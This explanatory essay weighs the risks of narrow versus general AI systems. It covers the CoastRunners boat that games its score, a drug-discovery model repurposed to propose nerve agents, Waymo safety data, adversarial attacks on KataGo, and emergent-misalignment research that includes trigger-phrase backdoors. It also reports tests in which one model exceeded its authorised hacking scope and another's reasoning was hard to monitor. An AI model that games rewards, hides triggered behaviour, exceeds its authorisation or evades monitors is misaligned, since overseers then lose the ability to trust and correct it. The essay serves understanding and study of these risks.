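Even for a system that is narrow in competence, "its task" can mean either what the developers wanted or the objective they programmed. In their 2016 article *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a case where the two differed. They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned from the points. It found a lagoon where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, and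 it never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

The agent only steered a boat in a game, so in one sense it stayed within its task, but it didn't do what its developers wanted. In a game this is harmless and easy to spot, since anyone watching can see a burning boat going in circles. It is harder to spot when the people checking a system look only at the score it learned from, because by that measure the boat did better than a human player.

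### How much harm one task can do

How much harm a system can do depends on its task and on what people connect it to. The worst a chess program can do is lose or spoil a game. A tenant-screening program produces only a score, but landlords use such scores to decide who gets a home. Wang and colleagues group it with hiring and credit-scoring systems, which raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency. A prejudiced program used by thousands of landlords affects far more applicants than one prejudiced letting agent does, which is one reason lawmakers have imposed duties on some task-specific systems.

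A narrow system can also help someone do great harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues described an example in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose model proposes possible medicines and predicts which molecules would be toxic, so that chemists can avoid them. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the company examined how someone might misuse the model. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold for toxicity. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, and new molecules the model predicted would be more toxic than any of these.

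The researchers made none of the molecules on the list, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. Producing a nerve agent from such a list also takes skill, equipment and ingredients that governments control. But these obstacles all lie outside the model, and none of them exist because the model is narrow. It did the same kind of work as usual, but for a different purpose.

Specialised biology models raise a similar concern. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that only 3 percent of the 375 it surveyed had any safeguards. The same year, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 AI tools for biology and placed 13 in the group that most needed action because of possible misuse. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download them.

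Safeguards that do exist may not last. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. Black and colleagues found in 2025 that further training could restore some of the missing ability. On one test the retrained model scored about 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. This suggests that people can partly undo the safeguard, but it doesn't show that the model would help an attacker much.

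Narrowness can make misuse harder to prevent. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse a request for help with a weapon, because the request and the surrounding conversation often reveal what the user wants. A model that takes in a DNA sequence and returns a number receives no such information. Protection has to come from elsewhere, such as limits on who can download the model or checks by the companies that make DNA to order.

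### What narrowness makes easier to test

The third premise goes too far in claiming that people can test the whole task, but narrow systems are much easier to test than general-purpose ones. Evaluators usually compare a task-specific system's answers with the known ones on a holdout set, meaning cases that the developers kept out of training. Wang and colleagues identify three properties that make such tests informative:

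- **A clear target.** The developers trained the system for a stated purpose, so evaluators know what to measure.
- **A bounded scope.** Evaluators can define which inputs the system will receive and what people will use it for, then check that the test covers them.
- **Reproducible results.** A second team with the same inputs, correct answers and measures can repeat the test and should get the same result.

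Suppose a hospital tests the X-ray system described earlier on 1,000 new images, of which 100 show a tumour. The system finds 92 percent of the tumours and correctly clears 95 percent of the 900 healthy patients, raising 45 false alarms. Another hospital can check both percentages using the same images. The system's overall accuracy is 94.7 percent, but a program that always answered "no tumour" would score 90 percent while missing every tumour. Even with a clear target, evaluators have to choose measures that reflect what matters to patients.

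Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are harder to test because they lack all three properties. They acknowledge that evaluating task-specific systems still poses technical and institutional problems.

Driverless cars show how far this kind of testing can go, because driving is a single task with an enormous variety of situations. Developers keep that variety manageable by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions under which they have designed the car to drive itself. Standardland's *ODD*, a glossary entry, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Other limits might concern weather, road type or roadworks.

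In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, divides the driving system's work into sensing its surroundings, identifying what is there, planning a response and controlling the vehicle. Developers test these functions in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a safety driver. They go back and forth between the three. For example, they can recreate an unexpected event from the road in simulation and try many variations. Once the software is mature, they drive it through its intended conditions often enough to build statistical confidence in it.

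### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the most extensive public record. Its cars are classed as "Level 4", which means they can do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

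| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

These rates imply that Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes with a reported injury, and that human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the figures are about 3 and 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

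Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

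Waymo is assessing its own product, but it publishes the underlying data, and an independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that insurers fund. After the researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, 64 Waymo crashes remained over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That rate was 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places. In San Francisco it was only 35 percent lower, and in Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo's competitors can't be compared this way because they don't publish how far their cars drive.

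The results apply only to the conditions in which Waymo drove. They cover surface streets in cities with little snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use roads the company has already mapped. Waymo adjusts the comparison for location but not for time of day, even though crashes are more common late at night. It also compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the results can't establish that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

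Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to support a conclusion about deaths alone. In the United States, slightly more than one person dies for every 100 million miles that people drive. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. When three deaths are expected, the probability of seeing none is roughly e^(−3), or 5 percent. So even if nobody had died, the result would barely meet the usual statistical standard for showing an improvement.

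Within these limits, the evidence is strong that a narrow system is doing a dangerous job more safely than the people who usually do it. The cars are fairly safe because Waymo has restricted where they go and tested them there for a very long time, not because driving is all they can do.

### What the tests leave out

A system with a low average crash rate can still handle a particular situation badly. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes some Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In Austin, one car did this while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The city's school district documented 19 violations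 in all.

Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. School buses are a normal part of the traffic Waymo's cars drive in, and the fault was already known. The law on stopping for them is also clear, so the difficulty didn't come from an unclear goal.

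Flooding caused a different problem. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road, which led to the recall of 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo had no permanent fix at the time, so it updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate. An advantage of a narrow system is that the company can often keep it out of conditions it can't handle and still offer a useful service.

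That works only if the developers know which conditions to avoid. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. At about 44 miles per hour, the car was then about 110 metres from her, and hard braking could have stopped it in roughly 30 metres.

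Uber's developers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would move into the car's path. The car's human safety operator was looking at a phone. The investigators named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

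The road in Tempe was on Uber's chosen test route, and people often cross roads outside crosswalks. Uber had stated where the car would drive but had not prepared it for everything that happens there. A stated operating domain shows where a company intends to use a car, but not how thoroughly the company has tested it for those conditions.

Even a domain with no such surprises can be too large to test in full. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 possible positions, so a program can check them all. Go has simple, fixed rules but about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so testers can only check a sample. If they run *n* independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A million games without a particular blunder would put its rate below about three in a million, but only for games like the ones in the test, and an opponent looking for a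 weakness won't play games like those.

KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was weak enough to lose to human amateurs. Its most striking method was to let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program.

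Several of the same researchers then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training KataGo on examples of the attack, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and building a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

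KataGo's defeats harm nobody, but they are a warning about other narrow systems. Go is nearly ideal for testing, since the rules never change, every game has a clear result and a program can play millions of them. Yet years of superhuman play didn't reveal a weakness that an amateur could exploit. Fraud detectors and spam filters also face people who search for their weaknesses, and their makers can't rely on average performance to predict how the systems will do against such people.

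*Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in AI systems, similarly warns that testing specialised systems only on their tasks can focus on isolated successes and overlook whether a system copes with variation and change. For a driverless car, a useful supplement to the crash rate would be a test of how it responds when its sensors disagree or it can't identify an object, which Uber's car handled badly.

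### Which systems the argument fits

The premises can fail separately, so it is worth checking each of them for the particular system and the way people use it.

| System | Acts only within its task? | Limited harm? | Do tests cover its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program on a phone | Yes | Yes | Not completely, but little depends on it |
| Spam filter | Yes | Mostly, though it may let fraud through or lose an urgent message | Only until spammers change their methods |
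| X-ray system | Yes | No: a missed tumour can be fatal | Largely, at hospitals similar to those in the test |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | No | Largely, within its operating domain, but rare situations remain |
| Model that predicts toxicity | Yes, but its user chooses the purpose | No, if someone misuses it | Tests of accuracy don't cover misuse |
| Returns assistant built on a general-purpose model | Not reliably | Depends on what else it can access | Only for ordinary requests |

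The first premise holds for every system that is narrow in competence, as long as "its task" means the objective the developers programmed. The second holds for few systems that people rely on for anything important. The third is never quite true of a complex task, but testing can come close enough when conditions are stable, nobody is trying to make the system fail, and mistakes are easy to detect.

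Only the chess program is safe more or less regardless of how well anyone has tested it, because chess is harmless. The safety of the X-ray system and the driverless taxi depends on keeping them within the conditions in which they did well. A hospital that buys a new scanner should test its software again on the new images, and a taxi company that expands to a snowy city can't rely on its record in Phoenix. The toxicity model's safety depends most on who has access to it, because more accurate predictions make it more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

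## What breadth and autonomy add to risk

The company with the toxicity model at least knew what kind of question its model would get, but the developers of a general-purpose model don't, because each user decides what to ask. That freedom makes the model useful, but also harder to check than a narrow system.

### Why tests cover only a sample of uses

General-purpose models are hard to test mainly because, unlike task-specific systems, they have no bounded scope. Testing 1,000 kinds of task in each of 50 languages and with each of 100 combinations of tools and documents would require five million cases, and people could word each case in countless ways.

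So evaluators test a sample of requests. If they try 100,000 and see no harmful answer, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about three in 100,000. For a model that receives a billion requests a day, that rate would still allow up to about 30,000 harmful answers daily. The estimate also assumes that the sample resembles what people will ask, which nobody can check before release.

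People use AI in ways that surprise experts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did some of the harm that flattering chatbots caused. They add that the election manipulation many had predicted had not happened.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to identify the "reasonably foreseeable" uses, misuses and abuses of a model. They also recommend tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet, having testers attack the model, and considering a staged release. This advice is sensible because the list of uses will always be incomplete.

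They also warn of correlated failures, in which one model fails in many places at once. Suppose ten hospitals use systems built independently by ten companies, and each system has a 1 percent chance of misreading a new type of form. On average, 0.1 hospitals will have the problem, and the chance that all ten have it is one in 10²⁰. If the hospitals all use one model with the same 1 percent chance of error, the average is still 0.1, but the chance that all ten fail together could be as high as 1 percent. Sharing a model can therefore lead to a crisis even if it doesn't increase the average number of failures.

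### Misuse in many fields, and plans that combine them

Few people other than chemists need a toxicity predictor, so its owner can ask prospective users who they are and why they want it. The maker of a general-purpose model can't restrict it to chemists without losing all its other users. The model is also available to fraudsters, propagandists and hackers, and a trick that gets past its refusals in one field may work in another.

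Safeguards also affect honest users. According to OpenAI, the launch version of Astra will review code for security flaws and help fix them, but won't write a working demonstration of an attack. Defenders use such demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real, so OpenAI plans to loosen the restriction through a programme called Daybreak.

Breadth also lets a system use several skills in one plan. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, observe that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, usually require a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge rather than one narrow skill.

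A five-step plan might need a different skill at each step and fail if any step fails. A model with a 90 percent chance of success at each step would complete the plan 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If its chance at one step were only 10 percent, it would complete the plan 6.6 percent of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.1). Raising that chance from 10 to 50 percent would make the plan five times as likely to succeed, although the average chance across the five steps would rise only from 74 to 82 percent.

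Real steps aren't independent, and a system can often try again. But the arithmetic shows how a model's weak spots can protect people for years and then quite abruptly stop. A human accomplice can also make up for a weak spot. Someone who does the fifth step personally, with a 90 percent chance of success, brings the plan's chance of success back to 59 percent without any improvement in the model.

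### Training on a narrow task can have broad effects

A company that wants a narrow product can fine-tune a general-purpose model on narrow data, but the effects may extend beyond the task. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues discovered this by accident and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later version of which appeared in *Nature*.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers contained praise for dictators, advice to commit crimes or claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers found a similar but weaker effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned"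 means acting against what people want or value.

A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and 6 percent on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

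The control experiments narrow down the cause:

- **Secure code.** Models that trained on code without the flaws did not become misaligned.
- **Flawed code for a good reason.** When the user in each example asked for insecure code for a security class, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, although the code was nearly identical.
- **Harmful requests.** Models that trained on examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests became more willing to help with them, but seldom gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore more than a loss of the habit of refusing.

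In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a particular phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained the phrase and almost never otherwise. Evaluators who didn't know the phrase could have tested the model at length and found nothing wrong.

The effect can even pass through data that looks meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code to make it misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They threw out any sequence containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training another copy of the original GPT-4.1 on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

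### Why the lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes the kind of character the model imitates. Models learn from text by and about many kinds of people, including villains and frauds. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so training on such examples may strengthen whatever in the model corresponds to untrustworthy people in general. Writing flawed code for a security class isn't evidence of bad character, which would explain why that control made such a difference.

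A competing explanation is that the breadth is a side effect. Training changes whatever helps the model write flawed code, and some of those changes also happen to affect its other answers. The explanations differ on whether a link between insecure code and, say, praise for dictators exists in the model before the harmful training begins.

Nadaf looked for such a link in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport.

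At each point in the text, this activity is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a vector *h*. Nadaf removed the part of *h* that distinguished reckless from cautious speakers, and kept removing it throughout fine-tuning:

*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

The columns of *U* are the directions that separate the two kinds of speaker, and *UU*ᵀ*h* is the part of *h* that lies along them. For example, if *h* were (3, 4) and *U* contained only the first axis, *h*′ would be (0, 4).

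After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. With these directions removed, the rate was zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model never trained on harmful data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also made the misalignment worse, as one would expect if each subject is further evidence of bad character.

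This is good evidence that the link existed before the harmful training, but it comes from one model. The treatment that prevented broad misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to teach the narrow behaviour without causing broad misalignment. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the most important control result in the model's written answers. After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measure of how the first training step shifted the model's preferences.

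*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers traced the features to web pages about villains and domination, but training on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment. Training on question-and-answer examples with the same content did, so the form of the data seems to matter as well as its subject.

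*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead examines whether the spread is surprising given how similarly the original model represents the different kinds of data. It also cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on one task alone.

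Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. The misalignment was uneven across questions, and a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would be worst. If this holds up, testers could focus on the questions where misalignment is most likely.

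All of these experiments used deliberately harmful data, so they don't suggest that training a shop's returns assistant on polite conversations will make it behave harmfully in other areas. But a developer who checks only whether the assistant handles returns correctly would miss an effect of this kind. AlphaFold doesn't carry this risk because it only predicts protein structures, so training it on wrong ones would just make its predictions worse.

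### Rating breadth and autonomy separately

Warnings about "general AI" often describe a system that is both broad and autonomous. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* rates systems on each, and on two further dimensions:

- **Autonomy** runs from 0, where a system does only what a person dictates, to 5, where it needs no oversight at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted these levels from those for driving automation.
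- **Efficacy** is how much the system can change its surroundings. It depends on the size of the effect and on whether the surroundings are simulated, physical, or reachable only through a person who acts on the output.
- **Goal complexity** runs from a single simple aim, through many aims that the system has to balance and put in order, to goals that it sets for itself.
- **Generality** is breadth, which they divide into five levels above a zero for systems that can't do any task.

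| Generality | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| 2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| 3 | Tasks in several areas that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 4 | Most areas of human mental work | None of the four they rated |
| 5 | All human mental tasks | None of the four they rated |

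Their full ratings, from 2025, are:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 is broader than the Waymo car but scores lower on everything else. It can discuss law, cookery and chemistry, but what it writes has no effect until a person acts on it. The car does little except drive, but it makes its own decisions and can kill someone. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but can't harm anyone, because it affects only a game.

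Claude 3.5 scores no higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on generality but higher on the other three dimensions. Part of the difference came from connecting the model to software, such as a web browser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile can change in this way even when the model stays the same, and suggest reassessing a system each time someone uses it in a new setting.

The ratings are rough judgements, and the efficacy scale has a gap that matters more now than it did in 2025. It distinguishes physical action from action through a human intermediary, but an agent can break into a hospital's computers without a body or a person's help. Such an agent should be rated high for efficacy, but the scale has no clear basis for that rating.

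Breadth mainly affects how many kinds of harm are possible, while autonomy affects how far a mistake can go before someone stops it. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing serious damage. If nobody checks them, the chance that at least one does serious damage is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of the damaging actions, the chance falls to about 2 percent. But checking every action takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so users have an incentive to check less.

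Autonomous systems can also go beyond what people have authorised them to do. After an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its permitted scope when a hacking task is difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time. Astra, although much better at hacking, never did so in the test.

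That result is encouraging and shows that a more capable model can be better behaved, but it comes from the developer's test of its own product. OpenAI reports in the same announcement that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. Reviewers of an autonomous system rely partly on its written reasoning.

### Why "not yet AGI" does not mean "not yet dangerous"

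For many kinds of serious harm, a system needs only one very strong ability, provided that its other abilities are adequate or that a person makes up for them. People who think AGI is far away sometimes conclude that serious danger is too, but this would follow only if a system had to match people at nearly everything before it could do serious harm.

Morris and colleagues describe a jagged model as one with a base level of general ability and greater ability in some areas. They think that systems with the right strengths could transform society long before they reach human level in every area. The risk also depends on which abilities are strong and which are weak. A model that is very persuasive but unreliable on facts poses a different danger from one that hacks well and is easy to get to break its rules.

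A gap between high skill and poor judgement is dangerous in itself. This has been called the "Golem Problem", after the clay giant of Jewish legend that carries out orders without common sense. A model that is excellent at coding but poor at judging context might do exactly what someone asked and cause damage that a sensible person would have foreseen.

An AI system's strength in some areas can also lead to gains in others. Morris and colleagues note that engineering work is a major bottleneck in AI research. A model that was very good at software but poor at original ideas could still remove much of that bottleneck and help its makers build better models.

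However, a jagged system may be unable to carry out a long plan across several fields without a person to fill the gaps, which would make it less likely to escape human control than a smoother one. Morris and colleagues accept this, and add that models whose minimum level of general ability is low will probably have limited effects despite some impressive strengths. Jaggedness offers less protection against misuse, because a person who wants the plan to succeed is involved from the start.

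The jaggedness index, which measures how unevenly a model performs compared with people, is therefore a poor guide to danger on its own. A model that matches the average person at four skills and is three standard deviations above average at hacking has an index of 1.2. If the other four skills all rise to two standard deviations above average, the index falls to 0.4, even though the model does everything at least as well as before and is much better at planning around its weak points. If scores are capped at three, a model could also go from three standard deviations above average at hacking to six without any change in its index. Tracking a model's strongest individual skills together with the minimum level it reaches across all skills avoids both problems.

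Astra shows what a dangerous peak looks like in practice. OpenAI rated it "critical" for cybersecurity, partly because of what it did in tests without its usual safeguards:

| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 78.5% | 100% |
| The same, using flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |

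The score of 100 percent is less informative than it looks. OpenAI built the second test, which uses recent flaws, because it was concerned that models might have seen some of the older ones in their training data. Astra solved well under half of the tasks in the second test, but that was still seven times the older model's rate. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate assessments by outside experts and others, it used unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected web browsers.

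Astra's successor did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and people still disagree about whether models of this kind count as AGI. A bank can't tell from either point whether its software is safe. Hacking takes programming, planning and persistence, so the model's exceptional skill at it depends on strong general ability. But the model became dangerous in this respect without being good at everything an office worker does.

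### The opposing view: AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think this reasoning gives too much weight to what models can do, and they set out an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. "Normal" here doesn't mean trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly.

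Their argument about safety depends on a distinction between capability and power, which their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) explains. Capability is how well a system can solve the tasks people set it, and it belongs to the system. Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on the tools, permissions and surroundings that people provide. The argument runs roughly as follows:

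1. A system can do serious harm only if it has power as well as capability.
2. People decide how much power to give it.
3. Businesses have strong reasons to keep systems under supervision, and regulation can strengthen those reasons where necessary.
4. So there is no level of capability at which people must lose control.

If this is right, we can't learn anything about what safety measures we need from a company's announcement that it has built AGI. A failure to reach AGI wouldn't be reassuring either, because no threshold separates safe systems from dangerous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor agree on this with people who worry far more about AI risk than they do.

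Several facts already mentioned support them. Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers partly because the company controls where they go. Claude 3.5 with a browser could do things it couldn't do in a plain chat window. A copy of Astra with no connection to other computers can't break into them, however well it hacks.

The second premise is the most doubtful, because some capabilities help a system gain power. Permissions are usually enforced by software that blocks certain actions, and Astra's special skill is finding ways past such software. If a company denies an agent access to a database, the denial works only as long as the agent can't break in or doesn't try. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI are outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. That is true of a missing robot arm or the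 need for a regulator's approval, but less clearly true of a password.

Their second premise also treats people as a single decision-maker. A careful bank may restrict its agents while a careless competitor, or a criminal with a downloaded model, does not. The third premise offers some reassurance about careless companies, which answer to customers and regulators, but little about criminals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The two flaws that Astra discovered during testing are a small counterexample, because knowledge of how to attack real software existed before OpenAI released the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running a model in a test is a kind of deployment. That would make their claim easier to defend but less informative, and they admit that their position strikes many readers as "almost tautological".

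Their view has changed somewhat since. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't rely on keeping these models from people who would misuse them. They want many defences at once, of which training models to behave well is only one. They say the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

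### What evidence would separate the two views

The most direct test would vary a model's capability and its power separately. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, careful limits should keep working as models improve. If capability is the greater danger, limits that worked for one generation of models should begin to fail for the next, even if nobody loosens them.

OpenAI has published something close to this for ordinary computer tasks chosen because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. It tested an older and a newer model, with and without automatic review of their actions. The figures are misbehaviour scores, so lower is better.

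| | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Adding the reviewer, an outside limit of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor favour, cut the older model's rate by about 80 percent, while switching to the newer model without the reviewer cut the rate by about 89 percent. The newer model is more capable but caused less harm, presumably because OpenAI had also trained it to behave better. These results count against a simple rule that risk rises with capability, and they show that a model's training can matter as much as the limits around it.

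These tasks don't show whether the reviewer would stop a model trying to get past it. In a different test, OpenAI made its reviewer easy to evade and gave the models tasks they could finish only by evading it. Astra never tried to get around a refusal, so the result is better evidence about its training than about the reviewer's strength. A stronger test would have outsiders deliberately train a capable model to evade controls, and repeat this with each new generation of models.

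Narayanan and Kapoor also make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Being wrong about persuasion would weaken their case more, because they rely partly on human supervisors to limit AI, and a system that could manipulate its supervisors would weaken that limit without breaking any software.

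Records of how organisations use AI would test the third premise. If businesses have strong reasons to supervise their agents, the records should show them expanding an agent's permissions only after it has worked reliably, and withdrawing permissions after accidents. If competition led most firms to grant wide access first and add checks later, that would count against the premise.

Another disagreement is whether AI can take over AI research, which could make capabilities rise faster than institutions can adapt. Kapoor and colleagues argue that progress on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence on this question, because real research is open-ended. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, people who expect rapid self-improvement will have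 a stronger case, although Narayanan and Kapoor have said that even a self-improving system would still face limits outside its own design.

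## Keeping AI narrow as a safety policy

Some researchers want to keep AI narrow to get its benefits without the risks that breadth and autonomy add. Anyone who proposes this has to say which systems count as narrow. The main proposals set different limits, and none would ban a system only because it can do many tasks.

### Broad ability from bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) suggests getting broad ability from a large collection of services instead of a single agent. Sotala (2020) quotes a definition of a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

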